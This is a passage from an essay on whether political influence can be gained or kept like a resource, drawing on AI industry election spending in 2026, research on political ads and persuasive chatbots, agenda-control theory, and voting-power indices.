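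Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). This was apparently the result Leading the Future had paid for, but if its money changed the outcome, it replaced one supporter of the RAISE Act with another. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) points out that Lasher had co-sponsored the act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two big AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children.

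Leading the Future's involvement may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits beforehand, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has a stake in this explanation, and millions of dollars of advertising supporting Bores probably explain some of the rise.

Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about warning other legislators. Such a warning can work even if the spending changes no votes, because a politician who fears an $8 million campaign may quietly drop a bill. Election filings don't record how often this happens.

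### The general election

The network spent more on Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped the Democrats win control of Congress.

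Campaign spending may win more votes per dollar for some groups than for others. When voters dislike an industry, its support for a candidate can give the opponent something to campaign against. A rival with the same budget and a better reputation would then win more votes with the same advertisements.

AI groups seem to have noticed this. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He also quoted a researcher at Public Citizen who thought the companies had underestimated how much people despised data-centre construction. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left, so a shortage of money did not hold it back.

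### Why a high win rate proves little

After the election, Fairshake's spokesman pointed out that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost.

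A group can get an impressive win record without affecting any election. If it supports 90 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance, it should expect about 93 winners even if its money changes no votes. The AI and cryptocurrency groups supported many candidates who were very likely to win. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) counted 105 safe bets among 171 contests, though these took only 18% of the money.

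Looking only at close races doesn't fully solve the problem, because even then donors prefer candidates who seem likely to win. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt addressed this by studying pairs of candidates who had run against each other more than once for the US House of Representatives. Because the candidates were the same, comparing their races gave a better estimate of the effect of spending. He estimated that an extra $100,000, in 1990 prices, raised a candidate's vote share by less than a third of a percentage point.

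Two of Sherrod Brown's Senate races in Ohio allow a cruder comparison. Cryptocurrency groups spent $40 million against Brown, a Democrat, in 2024, and he lost. In 2026 they spent $64 million on the race for the state's other seat, and he won. He had a different opponent and his party had a better year, so the money may still have had some effect, but the extra $24 million was not enough to outweigh those changes.

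White thinks groups support safe candidates to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their own win rates. Supporting a safe candidate could be a good investment even though it doesn't affect who wins, so election results alone are not enough to judge the spending.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

Donors ultimately want legislation, and the industry had already suffered a heavy defeat in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Several large technology companies had lobbied for this moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money, and then agreed on a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the moratorium. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

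The vote margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the deal had collapsed, senators had little reason to keep defending the moratorium, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Still, the budget bill needed only a simple majority, and the moratorium's supporters could not get one. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had argued against the moratorium, and they had their own state laws to protect.

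Leading the Future did not yet exist at the time of the vote, so the vote tested the industry's lobbying and not its election spending. One participant in the debate over gradual disempowerment argued that a large majority can still get its way through Congress if it cares enough, and the vote is also some evidence for that view.

Supporters of blocking state AI laws tried again at the end of 2025 with the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order couldn't repeal state laws, but it gave the industry part of what Congress had refused. Political spending may influence one sympathetic official more easily than a hundred senators, although Trump may have wanted the same policy anyway.

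Some state politicians resisted the pressure, at least in part. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after changes that brought it closer to a milder California law. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. According to Axios, he made AI money an issue in his 2026 state Senate campaign and won. Leading the Future was still campaigning for a federal override of state AI laws during that November's congressional elections.

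### What political money buys

Political scientists have long wondered why companies spend so little on politics. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) noted that candidates, parties and other groups spent about $3 billion on the national elections of 2000, when the federal government was spending nearly $2 trillion a year. Most corporate committees gave candidates much less than the law allowed. If donations bought policy at a good price, companies would have kept giving more until further donations were no longer worth the money.

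They explain this by saying that most political money comes from individuals who give because they enjoy taking part. They also reviewed about 40 studies of whether donations change how members of Congress vote. In roughly three-quarters of the cases, donations had no significant effect or seemed to move votes away from what the donors wanted.

They wrote before court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible, but the puzzle remains. White puts the AI groups' total spending for 2026 at $79 million, about one eighteen-thousandth of what Anthropic alone was worth when it listed its shares. Either the industry overlooked a very cheap way to gain influence, or its leaders doubted that more money would have bought much more of it.

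Political donations seem to buy access to officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment in which a campaigning organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All the members had donated to political campaigns, but the organisation mentioned this only in a randomly chosen set of requests. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote, and officials may meet donors without acting on what they hear.

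Political advertising has small effects relative to its cost. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed 49 advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign, to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. Seeing an advertisement changed people's rating of a candidate by about 0.05 on a five-point scale. It changed their voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. For six weeks before the 2020 election, Allcott and colleagues (2025) hid political advertisements from some of the more than 60,000 Facebook and Instagram users in their study. They detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

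Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) found that television advertising matters more in races for lower offices than in presidential elections, probably because voters know less about the candidates. Donors therefore have a better chance of influencing a congressional primary, where the party label doesn't help voters choose.

Testing can also make a large advertising budget more effective. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements worked better than others, but theories of persuasion did little to predict which. Campaigns can find the better advertisements by testing them, and the richest campaigns gain most because they can show them to the most people. AI that writes and tests thousands of versions would presumably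 add to this advantage.

### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Two large studies published on 4 December 2025 suggest that AI can be more persuasive than an advertisement if people will talk to it. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, people moved an average of 15.9 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 26.1 points. Between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

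The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's opinions of actual candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect researchers had found for presidential advertisements. In experiments with 1,530 people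 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part, and most were paid. A campaign has to persuade busy people to discuss politics with its chatbot, and the people most willing to do so may already support the campaign. In two experiments with 10,417 people, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Allowing for the cost of reaching people, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods. They also thought that ordinary methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

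On these figures, AI could roughly double the number of voters a campaign persuades per dollar, at least until the campaign runs out of people who will talk to its chatbot. The models in all three studies are now out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be about 1.6 points more persuasive, so today's models are probably more persuasive than those studied. But people still have to talk to the chatbot, and companies whose chatbots people already use have an advantage that a campaign can't quickly buy.

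Cheaper persuasion would not necessarily favour the rich. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, and a poorly funded campaign could use a similar model. If both sides have equally good chatbots and reach the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out. Voters' attention would then be the scarce resource, consistent with the objection to L Rudolf L, and money would help a campaign mainly if it could buy more of that attention.

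### What bans on vote buying do

Campaigns pay for advertising partly because they can't pay for votes. Federal law makes it a crime to pay someone to vote, or to accept the payment, in an election for Congress or the presidency. A donor with $1 million must spend it on persuasion, whose effect is small and uncertain, even if 10,000 people would have sold their votes for $100 each. The ban therefore makes money a much less efficient way to gain votes, and it stops voters from exchanging their votes for money.

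Buyers and sellers might both prefer a free market in votes, but other people would bear much of the cost. For example, a town of 1,001 voters might be deciding on a plan that would cost each of them $1,000. If 1,000 of them are equally likely to vote either way, there is about a one-in-forty chance that they will split evenly and the remaining voter will decide the result. Her vote is therefore worth about $25 to her. A developer could offer $30 a vote, buy 501 votes for about $15,000, and impose costs of about $1 million on the town. Once people expected the developer to win anyway, they might sell for even less.

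The secret ballot helps to enforce the ban on buying votes, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. It can also reduce wealthy people's influence. Before Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, many landowners controlled the votes of the people who worked on their estates. Baland and Robinson (2012), in *The Political Value of Land*, found that the reform lowered land prices in the areas where this had been common, evidently because the prices had included the value of controlling those votes.

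Rich donors still look for ways to pay voters legally. Before Wisconsin's 2025 Supreme Court election, Elon Musk announced that he would give two people $1 million each to thank them for voting. He deleted the announcement after critics pointed out that this was probably illegal, and said instead that the money would go to spokespeople for a petition against "activist judges". His political group also paid each voter who signed the petition $100. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on the election, and their candidate lost by about ten points.

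## Agenda control and a flying club's vote

Christiano doubted that groups could copy manoeuvres inside a parliament with obscure rules, and suggested that perhaps only groups able to replace the rules could steal strategies there.

In most committees and parliaments, somebody decides which options members vote on and in what order, a power political scientists call agenda control. International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes the manipulation of parliamentary procedure as one of the most effective and least visible ways to erode democracy. Such manipulation can work even when every member has one vote and the count is honest.

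### Three voters and three projects

Suppose a committee of three must spend a grant on a library, a park or a pool. Its members rank the projects as follows.

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Library | Park | Pool |
| Second choice | Park | Pool | Library |
| Third choice | Pool | Library | Park |

Ann and Cara prefer the library to the park, Ann and Ben prefer the park to the pool, and Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the library. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's ranking is consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician.

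The committee has a chair who doesn't vote. She puts two projects to a vote, and then puts the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library or park | Library | Library or pool | Pool |
| Park or pool | Park | Park or library | Library |
| Pool or library | Pool | Pool or park | Park |

The project the chair holds back always wins, so she can choose the result without voting. Ben could learn her method in a minute, but he can't use it unless he becomes the chair. Her position breaks the symmetry that Taylor's coalition theorem requires.

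A cleverer way of counting votes would not reliably solve the problem. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) explains that every method that meets three conditions fails to produce a consistent ranking for some sets of preferences: the group prefers one option to another whenever every member does, its ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and no single member dictates the result. This is a form of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

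### The flying club

In the 1970s Michael Levine, a lawyer, and Charles Plott, an economist, belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a new fleet of aircraft. They described what happened in a 1977 law review article and in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Preliminary meetings had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. The club would make its decision by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had an opportunity to shape the agenda, so they designed one to produce the fleet they wanted.

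Nobody can hold separate votes on a few hundred fleets in one evening, so Levine and Plott divided the decision into a series of questions, each of which would rule out many fleets at once. Members therefore had to choose between groups of fleets. Levine and Plott assumed that people do this in one of three ways: they vote for the group that contains their favourite, vote against the group that contains their least favourite, or choose the group that looks better on average.

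An invented example shows why the order of the questions matters. A club of 100 members must choose between large and small planes, and between buying new ones and keeping old ones.

| Members | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 40 | New large, old large, old small, new small |
| 30 | New small, old small, new large, old large |
| 30 | Old small, new small, old large, new large |

The 40 members in the first row want large planes, but if the club chooses small ones, they would rather not pay for new planes. Old small planes would beat each of the other fleets in a direct vote, so there is no cycle.

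If members vote for whichever side includes their favourite, and the first question is about size, small planes beat large ones by 60 to 40. Old planes then beat new ones by 70 to 30, and the club keeps its old small planes. If the first question is about age, new planes win by 70 to 30, because the 40 members who want new large planes vote for new. Small planes then win by 60 to 40. The club buys new small planes, even though 70 members would rather have kept the old ones.

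The second agenda might fail if members mainly want to avoid their worst outcome. For the group of 40, that outcome is new small planes, so any of them who vote this way will choose old planes in the first round. The designer needs at least 21 of the 40 to vote for the side with their favourite instead. Anyone who wants to control a vote in this way has to predict how people will vote as well as what they want.

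The club chose the fleet that Levine and Plott had aimed for. It might have done so under another agenda too, so they also ran laboratory experiments in which each participant's earnings depended on the option the group chose. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. They did not yet know the limits of that range and called their results a first step.

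Other members could have designed an agenda equally well, but the club was going to use only one.

### How far a series of votes can go

A chair who can invent new proposals has even more power. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are dividing £99,000, and whatever they don't take goes to a project the chair favours. They start with £33,000 each. The chair makes three proposals, and in each vote, members choose whichever of the two options gives them more.

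| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Chair's project | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £33,000 | £33,000 | £33,000 | £0 | |
| First proposal | £34,000 | £34,000 | £0 | £31,000 | Ann and Ben |
| Second proposal | £35,000 | £0 | £1,000 | £63,000 | Ann and Cara |
| Third proposal | £0 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £96,000 | Ben and Cara |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, and all three members end up much poorer than they began.

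The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that such chains are possible in a very wide range of cases. He considered policies that differ in at least two ways, such as how much a government spends and what share goes to roads. Each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whatever is closer to it. Voters are sincere, meaning they vote for whichever of the two options they prefer, without thinking about later votes. If no policy can survive a majority vote against every other, a series of proposals leads from any policy to any other, with each proposal beating the one before. A chair who knows every voter's preferences can therefore get almost any policy adopted.

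The condition that every policy can lose to some other one is easy to meet when policies differ along two or more dimensions, because an unbeatable policy then exists only if the voters' ideals happen to balance almost perfectly around it. If policies differ only in how much they cost, the amount that the middle voter wants beats every alternative. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to many other kinds of preferences and showed that a chair can reach policies that every voter likes less than some alternative, as in the division of the £99,000.

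The theorem doesn't limit how many votes such an agenda needs, so the agenda could be too long to be practical. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measured how close a group of voters comes to having an unbeatable policy. They drew each voter's ideal policy as a point on a map and looked at every line that leaves no more than half the points on either side. If all these lines met at one point, the policy there would be unbeatable. The lines usually don't all meet at one point, so the researchers used the smallest circle that touches them all.

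Each successful proposal can therefore move policy away from the circle's centre by at most twice the circle's radius. If the radius is 0.1 and the chair wants to move policy outward by 10, she needs at least 50 successive votes, which few committees would tolerate. Feld and colleagues concluded that agendas of a reasonable length will probably lead to policies near the centre. Chairs also rarely know exactly what everyone wants, and members may not bother to support a new proposal that they only slightly prefer.

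### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter can also benefit from a single vote. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978), the setter is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants the largest budget that voters will approve. Voters can only accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level already set by law.

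Suppose the median voter, who wants more spending than half of the electorate and less than the other half, would like to spend 10. She dislikes overspending by any amount as much as underspending by the same amount. If rejecting a proposal means a fallback of 0, she will accept any budget up to 20, because 20 is no further from her ideal than 0. The setter therefore proposes 20 and gets twice what she wants. If the fallback is 4, the most he can get is 16. If it is 10 or more, he can't get a majority for any increase.

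The setter gains more when rejecting the proposal would leave voters worse off. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that making officials seek approval for all taxes can lead to higher spending than letting them impose some tax without a vote. They thought zero-base budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget from scratch, might also raise spending on services nobody wants to lose.

All this holds only if no one else can put proposals on the ballot. If a taxpayers' group could offer a budget of 12, the median voter would prefer it to 20.

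### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts were a good place to test the model. Officials proposed the budget, and voters had to approve it if it exceeded a limit in the state constitution. The limit was based on the district's 1916 tax revenue, increased by 6% a year, so the fallback if voters rejected the budget was generous in some districts and zero in many others.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studied 111 of these districts that held budget votes in 1971. It estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials in districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than officials in districts just above it did. Most voters also seemed not to know how much state aid their schools received, which helped the officials by making rejection look more dangerous than it was.

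The threat of closure was real, since schools in some districts shut for several months after voters rejected their budgets. But voters could also resist, and only 69 of the 111 budgets passed at the first attempt. Another 25 passed on the second vote, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Officials did not always have to back down after a defeat. In 16 of the 42 districts that needed a second vote, they proposed the same budget again, and in three they asked for slightly more.

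The 14.3% increase is much smaller than the doubling in the simple example, but it measures only what happened at the closure threshold, not the officials' total advantage. Districts with different fallbacks may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

A change in the law provides better evidence. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" let districts spend at least as much as in the previous year even if voters rejected the budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, compared budgets before and after the change and found that the new fallback sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse. Officials still controlled the proposals, but they lost much of the benefit of that control.

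The size of a district seems to matter too. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that large districts in Oregon used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted between 1981 and 1986. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more as if they wanted the biggest possible budget, while small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted.

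### When members think ahead

In the first committee example, Ann could have spoiled the chair's plan. If the first vote is between the library and the park, honest voting leads to the pool, which Ann likes least. If she votes for the park instead, it beats the library and then the pool, and she gets her second choice.

If everyone thinks ahead like this, the chair needs a different order for each result, but she can still get any of the three projects. Strategic voting restrains her more when some options are plainly worse than others. Suppose the committee has already settled on the library, and the chair wants a more expensive builder to build it. All three members rank the expensive library just below the cheap one. The chair ranks the expensive library first, then the park, the pool and the cheap library.

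In 1984 the political scientists Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed that if members vote strategically, a chair who announces her whole agenda in advance can't win approval for an option like the expensive library. The cheap library beats it in a direct vote, and anything that beats the cheap library also beats the expensive one. The park is the best outcome the chair can get.

The usual procedure in English-speaking parliaments limits the chair further. Feld and colleagues point out that it normally includes the existing policy in the final vote, so a new policy can win only by beating it. Only the pool can beat the cheap library, so she would have to settle for the pool.

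For a long time this seemed to show that sophisticated voters were fairly safe. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, found that these voters are not safe if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. With three rounds, the chair can get the expensive library by proposing the pool first, then the park, then the library.

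Members can work out what will follow. If they approve the pool, the chair will use the last two rounds to move from the pool to the park and then to the expensive library. If they reject it, she will have time only to move from the cheap library to the pool and then to the park. The first vote is therefore, in effect, a choice between the expensive library and the park. Ann and Cara prefer the expensive library, so both vote for the pool, even though it is Ann's last choice.

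All three would be better off if they could agree to reject everything. But such an agreement would fail in the last round, when Ben and Cara could vote to replace the cheap library with the pool.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the chair always gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition holds in most problems with at least three dimensions and in those that involve dividing money. A chair can also create it by bundling a simple question with unrelated ones. When a majority can pass a proposal and the chair can add payments to it, three rounds are enough.

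The result depends on a deadline, such as the end of a budget year. Earlier researchers found that a chair has much less power if members can reconsider a decision indefinitely. The result also depends on only the chair being able to make proposals. If Ann could propose the cheap library again after the last vote, it would win three votes to none.

Legislatures can also limit a chair by dividing up the subject. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) describes members voting on one dimension at a time, much as separate committees deal with separate subjects. On each subject the middle member's view can win, and the chair can't start a cycle by trading between subjects. This moves some of her power to whoever decides which committee handles what.

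Cycles may also be uncommon in practice. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, used real voting data to check whether reordering the options could change the winner. A computer can quickly find an order that does this if one exists, but one very rarely did. Britain, Sweden and the US Congress put options against each other in pairs, so an option that beats all the others will win in any order. Much of Europe, including France and Germany, votes on options one after another until one gets a majority. Under that procedure, an option that beats all the others is certain to win only if it comes in one of the last two places.

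These results are reassuring about the order of votes, but the researchers assumed that every option would come to a vote. They did not test a chair's power to leave an option out.

### Changing the rules

Members can replace a chair if they dislike how she runs things, and this threat limits what she can take. Suppose members expect that without her they would each get £33,000 of the £99,000. To keep the support of two of them, she has to leave each at least that much. Her project can then get at most £33,000, instead of the £96,000 she could otherwise have secured. That is still a large sum, and it all comes from the third member.

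Groups also find it easier to agree on removing someone than on what comes next. In October 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 216 to 210 to remove its Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, and then took three weeks to elect another.

Choosing new rules can reproduce the original problem. Ann, Ben and Cara might decide to vote on the order of the votes. Ann would want the order that leads to the library, Ben the one that leads to the park, and Cara the one that leads to the pool. Their preferences about the orders would form the same cycle as their preferences about the projects, so whoever arranged that vote could choose the result. Drawing lots instead would take the decision away from the chair but would not give it to any majority.

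A chair may also be able to keep a rule change off the agenda. Joseph Cannon, Speaker of the US House from 1903 to 1911, chaired the committee that decided which bills reached the floor, so a proposal to weaken that committee normally had to get past him. In March 1910 a fellow Republican, George Norris, argued that he could raise the matter without the committee's permission because the Constitution lets the House make its own rules. Cannon ruled against him. The House overturned the ruling by majority vote, then voted 191 to 156 to remove the Speaker from the committee.

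In *Rule Breaking and Political Imagination*, Shepsle collects cases in which politicians got round a procedure by breaking or reinterpreting it. One chapter covers obstruction in the nineteenth-century House of Commons. In February 1881, after Irish nationalists had kept a debate going for 41 hours, the Speaker, Henry Brand, ended it even though no rule allowed anyone to do so. The Commons soon adopted rules for ending debates.

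Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, contrasts two views of such events. Rules can be seen as fixed limits within which people compete, or as part of the competition, so that a rule lasts only while the people who could overturn it choose not to. The second view is more favourable to Christiano's answer, because it implies that a chair's control over the formal agenda can't protect her from a determined majority indefinitely.

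Ninety-nine human groups facing one chair could probably replace the rules if they all wanted to. But they would need to act together, and they would be stopping the chair by outvoting her, not by copying her strategy. A chair who saw the danger could offer 51 of the groups slightly more than they expected from new rules and make up the difference by giving the other 48 less.

### What a chair can keep

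Alexander Fouirnaies found in 2018 that interest groups give larger campaign contributions to legislators with authority over procedure, a result Ali and colleagues cite. A chair can therefore use some of her influence to raise money. A rich group can try to gain influence by supporting candidates for chair, but only one candidate can hold the post at a time. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would bring policy back to what the median voter wants or leave the setter with some power.

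A hundred groups could take turns in the chair, each for one vote in every hundred. This division would be fair if all votes mattered equally, but the group in the chair for a vote on a new constitution would get far more than 1% of the influence. That group could also use its turn to propose ending the rotation.

Someone who controls an agenda can't save that power for later either. Levine and Plott's influence over the fleet lasted for one meeting. A former chair has no more control over the next agenda than any other member, even if she spent years learning how to use that control.

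Her decisions may outlast her, though, if they become the new fallback. Under Oregon's safety net, a district that had won a budget of 16 from voters who wanted 10 could keep spending 16 after the voters rejected its next proposal. Even if the superintendent who won that budget had retired, his successor would start from 16. Inflation would slowly reduce what that budget could buy.

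## Whether influence can be treated as a resource

Votes are easier to count than control over an agenda, and some institutions give certain members more votes than others. If influence behaves like a resource anywhere, it should do so in these institutions, and a member with twice as many votes should have about twice as much influence. The early history of the European Union is a good test of this.

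### A vote that could never decide anything

Between 1958 and 1972 the European Economic Community had six members, whose ministers made many decisions by weighted vote in a Council. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, even though the country had a quarter as many votes as West Germany with less than 1% of its population. Its vote would have mattered only if a proposal had exactly 11 votes without it, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes. Leech (2003) points out in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* that this follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on how ministers tend to vote.

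The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, extends this reasoning to the other members. It counts the situations in which a member could change the result by changing its own vote, and gives each member its share of the total. The other five members could vote in 32 ways, and Belgium decided the result only when they cast 10 or 11 votes in favour. That took two of the three large countries and the Netherlands, with or without Luxembourg. There are three possible pairs of large countries, so Belgium was decisive in six situations. The same method gives six for the Netherlands, ten for each large country and none for Luxembourg, or 42 in all. Each large country therefore had 10/42, or 5/21, of the voting power, Belgium and the Netherlands had 3/21 each, and Luxembourg had none.

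Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, and the Community adopted new voting weights, under which a proposal needed 41 of 58 votes to pass. The shares below come from Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*.

| Country | Votes in 1958 | Banzhaf share in 1958 | Votes in 1973 | Banzhaf share in 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each large country | 4 | 23.8% | 10 | 16.7% |
| Belgium and the Netherlands, each | 2 | 14.3% | 5 | 9.1% |
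| Denmark and Ireland, each | Not members | Not members | 3 | 6.6% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0% | 2 | 1.6% |

Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1/17 (5.9%) to 2/58 (3.4%), yet its vote could now decide the result. The four large countries had 40 votes between them, one too few to pass a measure, so Luxembourg could give them enough votes even if everyone else opposed them.

Leech found similar cases in the International Monetary Fund, where groups of countries share a seat on the board. In 2003 Spain, Mexico and Venezuela shared a seat with five Central American countries. Any two of the three larger members had a majority, and none of them could reach a majority with only the smaller countries' help. So the five smaller countries could never change a result, even by voting together, although they had 10% of the group's votes.

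*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) corrects the textbook story by explaining that Luxembourg was powerless only when ministers voted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. Other weighted votes also required the support of at least four countries, so the three large ones, which had 12 votes between them, needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg. Until the end of 1965, every member also had a veto.

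Luxembourg could gain influence through its neighbours too. If it had agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands to settle a shared position by majority vote and cast all five of their votes together, each of the three would have had an equal chance of deciding the result. Luxembourg also had influence that vote counts don't measure. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the governments talking and proposed a compromise.

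### Parsons on power as money

In 1963 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that power works in politics much as money works in an economy. People accept banknotes, which are useless in themselves, because they expect other people to accept them. Parsons thought voters similarly give a government general support, not tied to any one decision. The government uses this support to make decisions that bind everyone, including some unpopular ones. Without it, leaders would have to barter for support one decision at a time, and Parsons did not believe a complex society could work that way.

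Parsons compared political leaders to bankers. Suppose someone deposits $10 million in a bank, and banks must keep a fifth of their deposits in reserve. The bank lends out $8 million, the borrowers spend it, and the people they pay deposit it again. If this continues, the banks end up with $50 million in deposits and $40 million in loans. In his view, leaders can likewise do more with people's support than those people specifically authorised, so total power can grow. Leaders also face the political equivalent of a bank run if too many supporters demand results at once.

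In *Money and Power* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin found the comparison with banking the most promising part of the theory, but warned that people often misunderstand it. A bank can't lend money that nobody has deposited, and the process works only if borrowers' money returns to the banks. Similarly, leaders can't lend support they don't have, and they depend on the people who receive it to put it back into the system.

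If Parsons was right, influence would have some of the properties the strategy-stealing argument requires, since people could transfer it and save it for later. But the total amount of influence would vary, unlike the fixed total in Taylor's theorem. A group that kept the same share would therefore gain or lose influence as the total grew or shrank.

Parsons thought he had corrected a common belief that one person's gain in power must be another's loss. Baldwin replied that the leading theorists had never believed this. If Robinson Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each can affect the other's movements more than before, so both gain power. Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-Sum?*, also thinks that power can grow, and calls Parsons's account insightful but flawed.

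### Coleman's market for control

James Coleman, another American sociologist, developed a more exact model in the 1970s. People in his model control some events and care about others, so they trade control. A person's power is the total value of the control they held before trading. They divide this power among events according to their interests, which add up to 1. The value of an event is the total power that everyone puts toward it.

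Suppose A controls event 1 and B controls event 2. A has an interest of 0.25 in event 1 and 0.75 in event 2, while B has an interest of 0.5 in each. Let *a* and *b* be their power, which adds up to 1. A spends a quarter of *a* on event 1 and B spends half of *b* on it. Since A's power equals the value of event 1:

*a* = 0.25*a* + 0.5*b*

This means 0.75*a* = 0.5*b*, so *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.6. After trading, A has a quarter of the control over event 1 and half the control over event 2, and B has the rest.

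B has more power because A badly wants what B controls. If A came to care equally about both events, A and B would each have a power of 0.5, even though what each controlled before the trade would be unchanged. If A's interests stayed as they were but B's interest in event 1 fell from 0.5 to 0.1, A's power would drop from 0.4 to about 0.12. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a loss of this kind, in which people still control their own labour but states and companies no longer need it.

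A can avoid this risk by holding a share of the control over every event. If A and B each start with half the control over both events, each has a power of 0.5 whatever either wants. This is the index-fund version of the strategy-stealing argument applied to influence, and it works within Coleman's model.

Treating influence as a resource depends on dividing control over every event into shares, which makes more sense for a stock of energy than for a law. A quarter of the control over a law could mean a one-in-four chance of deciding it alone. It could also mean a quarter of the votes, which may give no control at all, as the Central American countries found.

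### Making votes spendable

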